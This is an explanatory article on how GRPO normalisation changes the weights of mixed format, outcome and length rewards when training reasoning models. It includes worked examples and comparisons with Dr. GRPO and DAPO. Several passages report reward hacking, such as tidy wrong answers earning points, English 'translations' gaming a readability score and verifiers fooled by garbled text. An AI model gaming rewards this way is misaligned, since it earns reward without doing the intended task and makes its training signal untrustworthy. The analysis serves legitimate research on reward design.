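# Combining format, outcome and other rewards when training reasoning models

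## How reasoning models are trained with rewards

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then usually learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning tends to come last. The model attempts problems, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing an answer with the known one or by running tests. Researchers call this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes such a check as a stronger training signal than subjective human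 judgement.

The reward is often a sum of several parts. One part rewards a correct answer, and others may reward following a template, staying within a length limit or getting a high score from a judge.

### One training step

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, divides a training step into six stages. The prompt "A notebook costs 3 dollars and a pen costs 2 dollars. What do 4 notebooks and 5 pens cost?" can go through all six. The answer is 22.

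The software draws a batch of prompts, including ours, and the current model writes several complete responses to each one. The responses differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for the same prompt form a group. Verma suggests groups of 8 to 16. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm described here, used 64. As the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), the software records the probability the model gave it.

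Next, a reward function scores every rollout. Suppose the group's four rollouts end in 22, 20, 24 and 22, and the reward is 1 for the correct answer, 22, and 0 otherwise. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 1.

A bare reward does not tell the training procedure how good a rollout was for that prompt. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the rest of the group instead. For rollout i in a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

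A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. In our group the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Had only one rollout been correct, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct rollout would then have had an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 each, so a rare success gets a harder push than a common one. (Some software divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation. The numbers then come out smaller, with the same signs.)

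The last two stages turn advantages into a change in the model. When the reward concerns only the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake in a rollout but recovers and ends with 22, GRPO therefore reinforces the mistake along with everything else. For each token, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its recorded one. It also clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. For a token with a recorded probability of 0.50 and an advantage of +1, raising the probability above 0.60 does not increase the objective any further. Many recipes add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The software then updates the weights, and the updated model writes the next batch of rollouts.

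Because GRPO only compares rollouts within a group, a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, whether all the rollouts were right or all were wrong. Verma describes a model with 32 billion parameters that trained on hard competition mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward and eight rollouts per prompt. In roughly 70% of the steps, both the reward and the loss were zero. The run looked like such a failure that Verma drafted the order to stop it, then noticed that the mean reward in the remaining steps was a healthy 0.48. The 70% figure is specific to that run, but the formula will produce steps with zero loss wherever prompts are very hard or very easy for the model.

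### What rewards pay for, and who scores them

An outcome reward scores the correctness of the final result, such as the share of tests that a program passes. A format reward scores whether the response follows a template, whatever its content. For example, *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives one point for an exactly matching answer and one for layout, which means a marked reasoning section followed by the answer after four hash signs. The layout point also requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, since a model could otherwise go almost straight to the answer. A well-laid-out response with a wrong answer and a very terse one with the correct answer can therefore both score 1 out of 2.

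A length reward depends on how long the response is. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a study of reasoning about video, gives the full reward up to a target length, then reduces it linearly as the response nears the maximum, because a sudden drop can make training unstable. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) computes it as the proportion of steps that are correct. A learned reward is a score from a trained model.

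The notebook prompt supplies an example of each. The lengths and the learned scores are invented for illustration.

| Reward | A response that earns it | A response that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Ends with 22 in the answer box | Ends with 20 in the answer box |
| Format | Reasoning in its marked section, then 20 in the answer slot | The bare number 22, with no reasoning section |
| Length, with a limit of 200 tokens | A solution of 60 tokens | A correct solution of 900 tokens that repeats the sum six times |
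| Process | 4 × 3 = 12, 5 × 2 = 10, 12 + 10 = 22 (three of three steps correct) | 4 × 3 = 14, 5 × 2 = 8, 14 + 8 = 22 (one of three correct) |
| Learned, from a model trained on readers' preferences | A clear explanation, scored 0.9 | A correct but cryptic line of symbols, scored 0.2 |

Most of the responses in the right-hand column reach 22, but the only one that earns the format reward gives a wrong answer. The rewards measure different things, so a response can score well on one and badly on another.

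Outcome, format, length and process rewards are named for what is scored, while a learned reward is named for its scorer, a trained model. Both rules and trained models can score either outcomes or steps, though people often speak as if process rewards always came from a trained model and outcome rewards always came from a rule. A rule can compare a final answer with 22, and so can a trained model that reads the response and decides whether "twenty-two dollars" means the same thing. For steps, the usual scorer is a process reward model, a network trained to judge them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead derives programmatic checks on each step from the declared types of its inputs and outputs, with no step labels and no trained judge.

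GRPO can use either rule-based rewards or trained reward models. It is best known for using rule-based rewards, but *DeepSeekMath* first ran it with trained reward models. In one version the reward model scored whole responses, and in another it scored individual steps. The labels for training these reward models came from a rule that checked the answers.

Rules and trained models fail in different ways when they score answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers also rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. Trained verifiers accepted many of these rejected answers but, unlike the rules, could be fooled by empty characters or garbled text. Some of the verifiers that did best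 on a fixed set of answers were the easiest to fool once a model was training against them.

### The format requirement inside the outcome reward

A response is free text, so an answer of 22 may appear among other numbers, such as 4, 5, 12 and 10. The reward function therefore first extracts a candidate answer, then compares it with the known one. To make extraction easier, developers usually ask the model to put its answer in an agreed place, such as a LaTeX box or a pair of tags. The model then earns the outcome reward when its answer is correct and in that place.

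Two textbook extractors show how much depends on the details. Verma's code accepts a response only if it contains exactly one box, and it compares by mathematical value. The code in Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, takes the last box, falls back on a line such as "Final answer:" if there is no box, and then compares the two strings character by character. Here is what each would pay for five responses that all reach the right total:

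| How the response gives its answer | Verma | Bista |
|---|---|---|
| One box containing 22 | 1 | 1 |
| One box containing 22.0 | 1 | 0 |
| A box around 12 on the way, a box around 22 at the end | 0 | 1 |
| "Final answer: 22", no box | 0 | 1 |
| "The total is 22 dollars.", no box | 0 | 0 |

If a correct response scores 0 because of its format and another in the same group scores 1, the first gets a negative advantage, and the update discourages the sound arithmetic in it.

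Verma argues against a more forgiving extractor, such as one that takes the last number in the text, because a model can then earn reward with text that merely resembles an answer. Verma also saw this problem in an evaluation, where a model reached its limit of 512 tokens before writing its boxed answer. The fallback rule took a number from the middle of the working, which made the model look broken. With a longer limit and strict extraction, it scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the untrained model, a difference that Verma treats as noise. Strict extraction plus comparison by value seems better, though the model must still follow the required format.

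Rules sometimes reject correct answers over matters of form, and Huang and colleagues measured a rate of 14%. *TinyV* (2025) used language models to recheck responses that a rule had marked wrong in a large mathematics dataset, and found that the most common causes of wrongful rejection were differences in language, formatting and notation. There is some evidence that wrongful rejection during training lowers performance. Huang and colleagues trained one model with a rule alone, and another with the same rule plus an untuned language model that gave a second opinion on each rejected answer. The second model averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests, against 55.0% for the first.

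The same requirement can distort the measurement of what training achieved. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the stored outputs of published models from before and after reinforcement learning in two ways. When the extractor read only the box, training appeared to raise one model's accuracy on 500 science questions by 30.6 points. When it also accepted answers stated in the text, the gain was 9.8 points. Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, 82% of the reported gain came from changes in where the models wrote their answers.

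A hidden format requirement matters most when the model does not yet meet it. The effect almost vanished on a pair of 32-billion-parameter models from another training recipe, because the untrained model already boxed its answers when asked. It was also close to zero on ordinary mathematics problems, where both the trained and the untrained models boxed 96 to 97% of their readable answers.

### Why designers add rewards

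Designers add a format reward partly because the outcome reward teaches formatting only indirectly, since a response must be correct before its formatting is rewarded. On hard prompts, every rollout in a group may fail, and then the model learns nothing from that group. A format reward gives the model something it can earn from the start. A template also separates the reasoning from the answer, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives as a reason for its format reward.

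Other rewards and penalties address qualities that correctness doesn't cover. A correct solution can be needlessly long, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes length penalties as a way to balance accuracy against the number of tokens. A correct solution can also be hard to read. DeepSeek's model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the company added a reward based on the share of words in the target language. For requests with no checkable answer, such as requests for advice, a learned reward may be the only practical option.

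Bista writes the combined reward as a weighted sum, with positive terms for the answer, the process and the format, and negative terms for unsafe content and length. Bista advises that the answer term should usually dominate, and warns that too much weight on format can produce perfectly formatted wrong answers, while too large a length penalty can discourage reasoning that the problem needs.

Bista's own sample code makes the extra points easy to get. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.3 for any answer the extractor can find and 0.2 if the response contains the word "Step" or "Therefore". The response "Therefore, final answer: 7" to the notebook prompt is wrong but still scores 0.5.

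That response is a small case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a model raising the reward it trains on while the true objective falls. The difference matters for mixed rewards. Verma describes a common complaint in which the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays at exactly zero. This counts as reward hacking under the broad definition, because the model earns the format reward without solving a single problem, but not under the narrow one, because accuracy hasn't fallen.

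*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that any non-trivial reward that stands in for the true objective can be exploited, unless it ranks every possible behaviour exactly as the true objective does. Experiments are still needed to determine whether training will find an exploit.

Hacking can also be hard to recognise from the scores. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions, with and without a length reward. Without the length reward, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.0 on the project's benchmark and averaged 149 tokens per answer. With it, the model scored 48.6 and averaged 97 tokens, about the length of the reference answers. The paper calls the higher score verbosity hacking. That may well be right, but some of the extra words could have made the instructions better, and the benchmark score alone cannot distinguish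 hacking from real improvement.

Suppose all four rollouts for the notebook prompt are wrong, but two follow the template. The outcome reward is zero for all four, so it produces no update. With a format reward added, the whole update pushes the model towards the template. This may help if correct answers soon follow and the extractor can now find them, but the model may also never learn anything else from such prompts. The coefficients alone don't determine whether an added reward helps the model towards correct answers or dominates training, because GRPO's normalisation changes how much each reward counts.

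## What happens to the weights when rewards are added together

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each rollout's total reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the effect of each weight depends on the rewards of the whole group. Giving the outcome reward a weight of 1 and the format reward a weight of 0.1 therefore does not guarantee that a correct answer will count ten times as much as good formatting.

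The examples below use groups of eight rollouts. A correct answer earns 1, a well-formatted response earns the format weight w, and the total is the sum of the two. The standard deviation is the population version, which divides by 8. (With the sample version, as in the code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an advantage of 1 would be 0.94.)

### Three groups of eight

In group A, all eight responses have wrong answers, but four are well formatted. Four totals are w and four are 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both w/2. A well-formatted response gets an advantage of (w − w/2) / (w/2) = +1, and a badly formatted one gets −1. The weight cancels, so these advantages push the model towards the template equally strongly whether the designer chose 0.1 or 1.

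In group B, four of the eight responses are correct and all eight are well formatted. Correct responses total 1 + w and wrong ones total w, so the mean is 0.5 + w and the standard deviation is 0.5. Correct responses get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1, whatever w is, because the format reward adds w to every total and subtracting the mean removes it.

In group C, the four correct answers are badly formatted and the four wrong ones are well formatted, so each correct answer totals 1 and each wrong one totals w. With w = 0.1, the correct answers get +1. With w = 1, every total is 1 and the group provides no signal. With w = 2, the correct answers get −1, and training favours the wrong ones. The change around w = 1 is abrupt, with correct answers still getting the full +1 at w = 0.99 and the full −1 at w = 1.01.

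| Group | Responses | Advantage at w = 0.1 | At w = 1 | At w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all wrong, half well formatted | Well formatted | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B: half correct, all well formatted | Correct | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C: correct ones badly formatted, wrong ones well formatted | Correct | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The other four responses in each group get the opposite advantage. The intended ratio of ten to one does not appear in the table, but it does appear when correctness and formatting vary independently. Suppose two responses are correct and well formatted, two are only correct, two are only well formatted and two are neither. With w = 0.1, their advantages are +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, respectively. Being correct then raises the advantage by 1.99, and being well formatted raises it by 0.20.

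The cancellation in group A is not quite exact in real software, because the software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the exact formula for their training code, where the constant is 0.000001. At that value, w would have to fall to 0.000002 to halve the advantages in group A.

Gwak and Ritter's own reward is designed very cautiously, but it can run into the same problem. A response earns +1 if it agrees with the group's most common answer and −1 if it doesn't, and agreeing responses also get an adjustment of at most 0.05 either way. The adjustment can never lift a disagreeing response above an agreeing one. But if all the responses agree, even on a wrong answer, only the adjustment varies, and normalisation scales it up to advantages of ordinary size.

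Raising the outcome weight doesn't help in these groups either. An outcome weight of 5 would still give ±1 in group B and would only multiply zeros in group A. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) likewise notes that a bonus proportional to correctness disappears under normalisation if correctness is all that varies in a group.

In *Mental-R1*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) encountered this cancellation with a model that assesses mental health from text. They gave correct answers a larger weight for rare labels and small datasets, and kept the weight fixed for each prompt. They explain that the weight matters only when answers and formatting both vary within a group, so it stops having an effect once the model follows the format reliably. The weight, meant to compensate for uneven data, therefore acts mostly early in training.

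### The general rule

The three groups are special cases of a formula. Let w_k be the weight of reward k and σ_k its standard deviation within the group. Let z_ik be the number of standard deviations by which rollout i is above or below the group's mean on that reward. The advantage of rollout i is then

A_i = Σ_k (w_k σ_k / σ) z_ik

where σ is the standard deviation of the total reward:

σ² = Σ_k w_k² σ_k² + 2 Σ_{j<k} w_j w_k Cov(r_j, r_k)

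The effective weight of reward k is w_k σ_k / σ, where w_k is its coefficient, σ_k is its standard deviation within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the combined reward. A reward that doesn't vary within the group has σ_k = 0, so its effective weight is zero whatever its coefficient. If reward k is the only one that varies, σ equals w_k σ_k, and its effective weight is 1 for any positive coefficient.

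In group C with w = 0.1, correctness and formatting each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their covariance is −0.25. Therefore σ² = 0.25 + 0.0025 − 0.05 = 0.2025, and σ is 0.45. The effective weights are 1.11 for correctness and 0.11 for formatting, which keeps the ratio at ten to one. However, the two rewards partly cancel on every rollout, leaving an advantage of 1.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, state a closely related rule in terms of correlation. With the coefficients folded into the rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

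Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + Σ_{j≠i} Cov(R_i, R_j)) / (σ σ_i)

The proof assumes an infinitely large group, but the formula also holds for a finite group if the variances and covariances are calculated from that group. When the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σ_i / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the summed reward. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training on their sum is almost the same as training on the more variable reward alone.

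Because of the covariance term, training can also favour a quality with little or no weight of its own. If the correct responses in a group happen to be the well-formatted ones, formatting is perfectly correlated with the advantage even without a format reward.

Dividing by σ does not change the balance of rewards within a group, because every term is divided by the same σ. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and shows how one reward can still dominate σ. In its example with four rollouts and three rewards, the reward with the largest scale contributes 91.1% of the variance of the total, so it largely determines how strongly the update responds to all three rewards.

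The division does change how groups compare with each other. Without it, a format weight of 0.1 would give advantages of ±0.05 in group A, a tenth of the ±0.5 in group B. With it, the advantages in both groups are ±1, so the low format weight no longer makes group A count less than group B in training.

### Scale, ease and saturation

A reward's effective weight can differ from its coefficient because of the reward's numerical scale, how easily the model earns it, or whether some reward in the mixture has saturated.

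The simplest source of imbalance is a difference in scale between rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The correctness reward's standard deviation can reach 3, while the format reward's cannot exceed 0.5. With equal coefficients, correctness can therefore have six times as much influence. A designer can adjust the coefficients to correct this, at least when the ranges are known in advance.

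A reward's influence depends on how much its scores vary in practice, not just on their possible range. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With one of the models, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores throughout training. GRPO raised readability from 0.70 to 0.86, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Another model produced a "translation" in English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words.

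Two rewards with the same range can still have different effective weights if one is easier to earn. If a reward is either 0 or 1 and a share p of the rollouts earn it, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 if half the group earns the reward and 0.33 if one rollout in eight does. That difference is modest, but it can be much larger on hard prompts because the outcome reward often doesn't vary at all.

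Suppose the model solves a prompt 2% of the time and follows the template half the time. The chance that all eight rollouts are wrong is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, while the chance that all eight have the same formatting is below 1%. Most groups for this prompt therefore resemble group A, where lowering the format weight from 1 to 0.1 makes no difference. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues found that models often optimize mainly for a much easier reward regardless of the weights, and that even a large difference in weights may not prevent it.

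Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated how common such groups are from recorded success rates on 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. With eight rollouts per problem, 44% of groups would be entirely right or entirely wrong. Their calculation involves only a correctness reward, so these groups provide no signal. If an auxiliary reward varied within these groups, it alone would decide their updates. The share of such groups depends on the model and the problems, and a trainer could reduce it by choosing problems of medium difficulty.

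An easy reward can lose its influence once the model has learned to earn it. When nearly every response follows the template, groups resemble group B and the format reward has saturated. This does little harm if the model keeps following the template. It is more of a problem when the outcome reward saturates, because the auxiliary rewards then determine the training signal on prompts the model has mastered.

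*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a group of eight correct answers, one of which has a slightly lower auxiliary score than the rest. Under GRPO, that answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.01. A wrong answer in a half-correct group gets only −1, so a trivial flaw in a correct answer can be penalised more than a wrong answer in another group. The paper itself works with a method that standardises each reward separately, for which the figures are −2.47 and −1.87 respectively. Near the end of one of its training runs, 16% of the mathematics groups that contributed to the update contained only correct answers.

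Researchers disagree about whether this takeover is a fault. *EFRame* (2025) argues that it can cause misleading updates and lead to reward hacking, since a wrong answer may be reinforced merely for being shorter. To avoid this, it uses binary rewards wherever possible. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) treats the same effect as useful, arguing that learning stalls when all the answers in a group have the same accuracy score and that a diversity reward restores the missing variance.

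The two views are compatible because they concern different auxiliary rewards. A reward for varied reasoning may be worth pursuing even when every answer in a group is right, while a preference for slightly shorter answers may not be, particularly when every answer is wrong. In both kinds of group, the designer can't use the coefficient to set how much the auxiliary reward matters.

### Different totals, the same advantages

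Normalisation also discards information about how good a response was. Liu and colleagues show this with two rollouts that each receive two rewards of 0 or 1, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. Ignoring order, there are six possible pairs of totals. With the sample standard deviation, which they use, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071, while the three pairs with equal totals give zeros.

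When a pair of responses has total rewards of (0, 1), each total is 0.5 away from the mean and the standard deviation is 0.7071. With totals of (0, 2), the distance and the standard deviation both double, so their ratio is the same. If the other response in the pair fails completely, a response that is correct and well formatted therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that is only well formatted.

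*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the sign of the difference between their total rewards. Larger groups also keep the relative spacing of the totals. But two groups still get identical advantages if their totals differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. If four of eight responses earn both rewards and the other four earn neither, the advantages are ±1, the same as in group A, where nobody solved the problem.

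Adding the rewards loses some information before the division. With equal weights, the correct and the wrong responses in group C all total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with three rollouts, where two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other, so all three total 1.

Unequal weights avoid these exact ties, and a weight of 0.1 gives each of the four combinations a different total. But when a group has only two different totals, the distance between them is still lost. Liu and colleagues' remedy is decoupled normalisation, which standardises each reward within the group before applying the weights and adding the results.

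### Removing the standard deviation

If the division causes the trouble, one remedy is to leave it out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this in a method called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 also leaves it out. Dr. GRPO also removes a separate division by response length.

The original objection to dividing by the standard deviation, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, was that it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The paper's experiments rewarded only correctness, so the objection did not concern mixed rewards. Bay and Yearick calculated the effect exactly. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k)) / G, and each correct answer has an advantage of (G − k) / (Gσ). Summed over the k correct answers and divided by G, that comes to k(G − k) / (G²σ),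 which equals σ. The wrong answers contribute −σ in the same way.

A GRPO update is therefore σ times the difference between the average direction that makes correct responses more likely and the average direction that makes wrong ones more likely. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so its multiplier is σ². Both methods give less weight to groups in which most answers are correct or most are wrong, but Dr. GRPO reduces the weight proportionally more. In a group of eight, going from four correct answers to one lowers the multiplier from 0.50 to 0.33 under GRPO, and from 0.25 to 0.11 under Dr. GRPO.

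For mixed rewards, removing the division makes the advantages in group A proportional to the format weight w, at ±w/2. In group C they become ±(1 − w)/2, so the preference for correct answers weakens gradually as w approaches 1. Under GRPO, that preference stays at full strength until w reaches 1 and then suddenly reverses. The reward pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) also get different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1.

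*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division but discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. It then samples more prompts to replace them. The table compares the three methods at a format weight of 0.1.

| Responses | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, well formatted | +1 | +0.05 | Group discarded |
| Group B, correct | +1 | +0.50 | +1 |
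| Group C, correct | +1 | +0.45 | +1 |

DAPO's filter prevents an auxiliary reward from taking over when correctness doesn't vary. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, recommend it for that reason, after showing that the coefficient of their length penalty cancels when every answer is correct. However, the filter also discards groups where a struggling model could have learned from a format reward. The published method checks whether the answers are correct, but Bay and Yearick describe it as dropping groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation. The two are equivalent if correctness is the only reward. With a mixed reward, group A has a non-zero standard deviation, so a filter that checked the total would keep it.

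Neither alternative solves the conflict in group C, where all three methods favour the wrong answers if the format weight is above 1. Removing the division separates some totals, but Liu and colleagues found that it allows only modestly more distinct sets of advantages than GRPO as the number of rollouts or rewards grows.

Removing the division also makes the size of an update depend on the scale of the reward again, which the division was there to prevent. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the advantages ten times larger. In a mixture of tasks, prompts with scores between −3 and 3 can outweigh prompts with scores of 0 or 1 simply because of the difference in scale. Within each group, a highly variable reward still dominates the others, because the division never changed their relative weights.

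Ichihara and colleagues saw this in a toy problem, where an algorithm repeatedly chose among 50 options and received three noisy rewards for each choice. Most of the noise had a standard deviation of 10 for one reward, 1 for another and 0.1 for the third. Both GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all. The most variable reward was just the noisiest, so a reward can have a large effective weight without containing much useful information.

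Rare successes also get a weaker push under Dr. GRPO. One correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of +0.88, compared with +2.65 under GRPO. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. *DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO has its own difficulty bias, proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. This is the σ² in Bay and Yearick's formula. Whether it counts as a bias depends on the goal. Weighting by σ² follows from maximising average accuracy, but a trainer who cares especially about hard problems may prefer to keep GRPO's division by σ.

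### Graded rewards

A graded reward, such as a judge's score or the share of tests that a program passes, can take values between 0 and 1. It is more exposed to these effects than a binary reward because rewards within a group can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If a judge gives four responses 0.81 and four others 0.80, and nothing else varies, their advantages are +1 and −1. That is the same gap as between right and wrong answers in group B, although the judge might reverse the order on a second reading.

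Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that, for groups of eight binary rewards, dividing by the standard deviation scales groups by factors that differ by at most 1.51 times, because any nonzero standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5. Graded rewards have no such minimum. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films and other titles, using replies from Reddit. If the reward is the share of people who suggested a title, a title that one of 40 people suggested can get the same advantage as a title that all 40 suggested.

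One training run with this reward did diverge. A measure of the model's drift from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But the same reward worked well on a different model with additional controls on length. Li and colleagues describe the fortyfold amplification as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

Binary rewards with different weights don't fully avoid the problem, because their sum is graded. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the smallest non-zero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.033, when one response differs from the rest only in its formatting. The largest is 0.55, when half the responses earn both rewards and half earn neither. The largest is therefore almost 17 times the smallest, compared with 1.51 times for a single binary reward. A small coefficient creates small differences in reward, which are then magnified when they are divided by a small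 standard deviation.

### From advantages to real training

These calculations start from a given group, so they cannot show how often each kind of group occurs during training, and the mix changes as the model learns. The two available figures are hard to compare. Bay and Yearick's 44% is an estimate from recorded success rates and includes groups with only wrong answers. The 16% from Leng and colleagues comes from late in a real run and covers only groups with all answers correct.

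Coefficients also still matter in groups where several rewards vary. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 250 steps of GRPO, once with a penalty of 0.0002 per redundant token and once with a penalty of 0.0005. With the smaller penalty, accuracy improved by 4.0% more and length fell by 4.4% less. Some of the gap between the two runs could be due to chance, but the result is what one would expect if the coefficient cancels in some groups and not in others.

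Removing the division does not guarantee better results either. Leng and colleagues removed it in a run with auxiliary rewards, including one for length, and the model scored more than six points lower in mathematics than one they had trained without those rewards. However, the model without those rewards was trained with decoupled normalisation, so the two runs differed in more than one way.

Gwak and Ritter point out that the size of an update depends on the gradients, clipping and any penalty for drifting from a reference model, as well as on the advantage. In group A, GRPO reinforces every token of the well-formatted responses, including their mistaken arithmetic. If the mistakes are unrelated to the formatting, they should largely average out over many groups, and the model may learn the template with little harm to its reasoning. If good formatting tends to accompany hasty reasoning,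 the model could learn to reason hastily too. The advantages are ±1 in both cases, so the size of the damage, if any, has to be measured in training.

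## Which combinations keep correct answers the best strategy

A designer can check a reward formula before training by working out which behaviour earns the most reward on average. If that behaviour isn't answering correctly, more effective training will make the model worse. Researchers call a way of behaving a policy, which for a language model means the probability of each possible response to each prompt. The optimal policy is the one with the highest average reward.

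### Four formulas

Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let f be 1 for a response that follows the template and 0 for one that doesn't. A designer can add the two rewards, multiply them, give a format bonus only for correct answers (a conditioned reward), or subtract a penalty p for bad formatting.

| Response | Sum: c + wf | Product: cf | Conditioned: c + wcf | Penalty: c − p(1 − f) |
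|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formatted | 1 + w | 1 | 1 + w | 1 |
| Right, badly formatted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Wrong, well formatted | w | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 | −p |
| Does right but untidy beat wrong but tidy? | If w < 1 | No, they tie | Always | If p < 1 |

In GRPO, subtracting a penalty of p for bad formatting has the same effect as adding a bonus of p for good formatting. If c is the correctness reward and f is the format score, the penalized total c − p(1 − f) equals c + pf − p, which is the bonus total lowered by p for every response. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages are identical. A penalty that replaces the whole reward, such as −1 for any badly formatted response, is not equivalent to a bonus. It always gives a right answer in the wrong format a lower reward than a wrong answer in the right format.

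Wang and colleagues use both bonuses and penalties to train their model for mental health assessment. A response gains η for a right answer and loses η for a wrong one, and it gains α for good formatting and loses α for bad formatting. A right but badly formatted response totals η − α, and a wrong but well-formatted one totals α − η, so the right one scores higher only if η is greater than α. η depends on the label, so this condition can hold for a rare label but fail for a common one.

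A conditioned reward also works with graded scores. In Liu and colleagues' general formula, one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold t. For example, a designer could reward formatting only when a program passes at least 80% of its tests.

The product and the conditioned reward give no credit for good formatting when the answer is wrong. This also removes the main benefit of a format reward on hard prompts, because every response in a group of wrong answers scores 0. The product has the same drawback as strict answer extraction, since a correct but badly formatted response scores no higher than one that is both wrong and badly formatted.

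All four formulas give their highest reward to a correct, well-formatted response, so a model that can reliably produce one maximizes its reward by doing so. The optimal policies differ between formulas only when the model can't reliably get the answer or the formatting right and has to choose between risks.

### The safe guess

Suppose a model can either guess immediately in perfect format or work through the problem and risk a format error. Its total reward is the sum of a format reward w and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The verifier reads the answer only from the agreed place, so the model gets neither reward if it makes a format error. If a guess is right with probability g, guessing earns w + g on average. If working through the problem leads to a format error with probability e, and otherwise to a correct answer with probability a, it earns (1 − e)(w + a) on average.

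Take e = 0.3, a = 0.5 and g = 0.2. With w = 1, the guess earns 1.2 and the attempt 1.05, so guessing is the better policy. With w = 0.1, the guess earns 0.3 and the attempt 0.42, so trying is better. The two are equal at

w = ((1 − e)a − g) / e

which is 0.5 here. Keeping w below 1 is therefore not enough. At w = 0.7 the guess still wins, by 0.90 to 0.84.

The other formulas give different thresholds for the same model:

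| Formula | Guess earns | Attempt earns | Is attempting better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | w + 0.2 | 0.7(w + 0.5) | If w < 0.5 |
| Sum, with a verifier that can read badly formatted answers | w + 0.2 | 0.7w + 0.5 | If w < 1 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Conditioned | 0.2(1 + w) | 0.35(1 + w) | For any w |
| Penalty | 0.2 | 0.35 − 0.3p | If p < 0.5 |

A more lenient verifier doubles the safe range for w, because a formatting error then loses only the format reward. With the product or the conditioned reward, the choice between attempting the problem and guessing doesn't depend on the format weight, only on which is more likely to produce a correct, readable answer.

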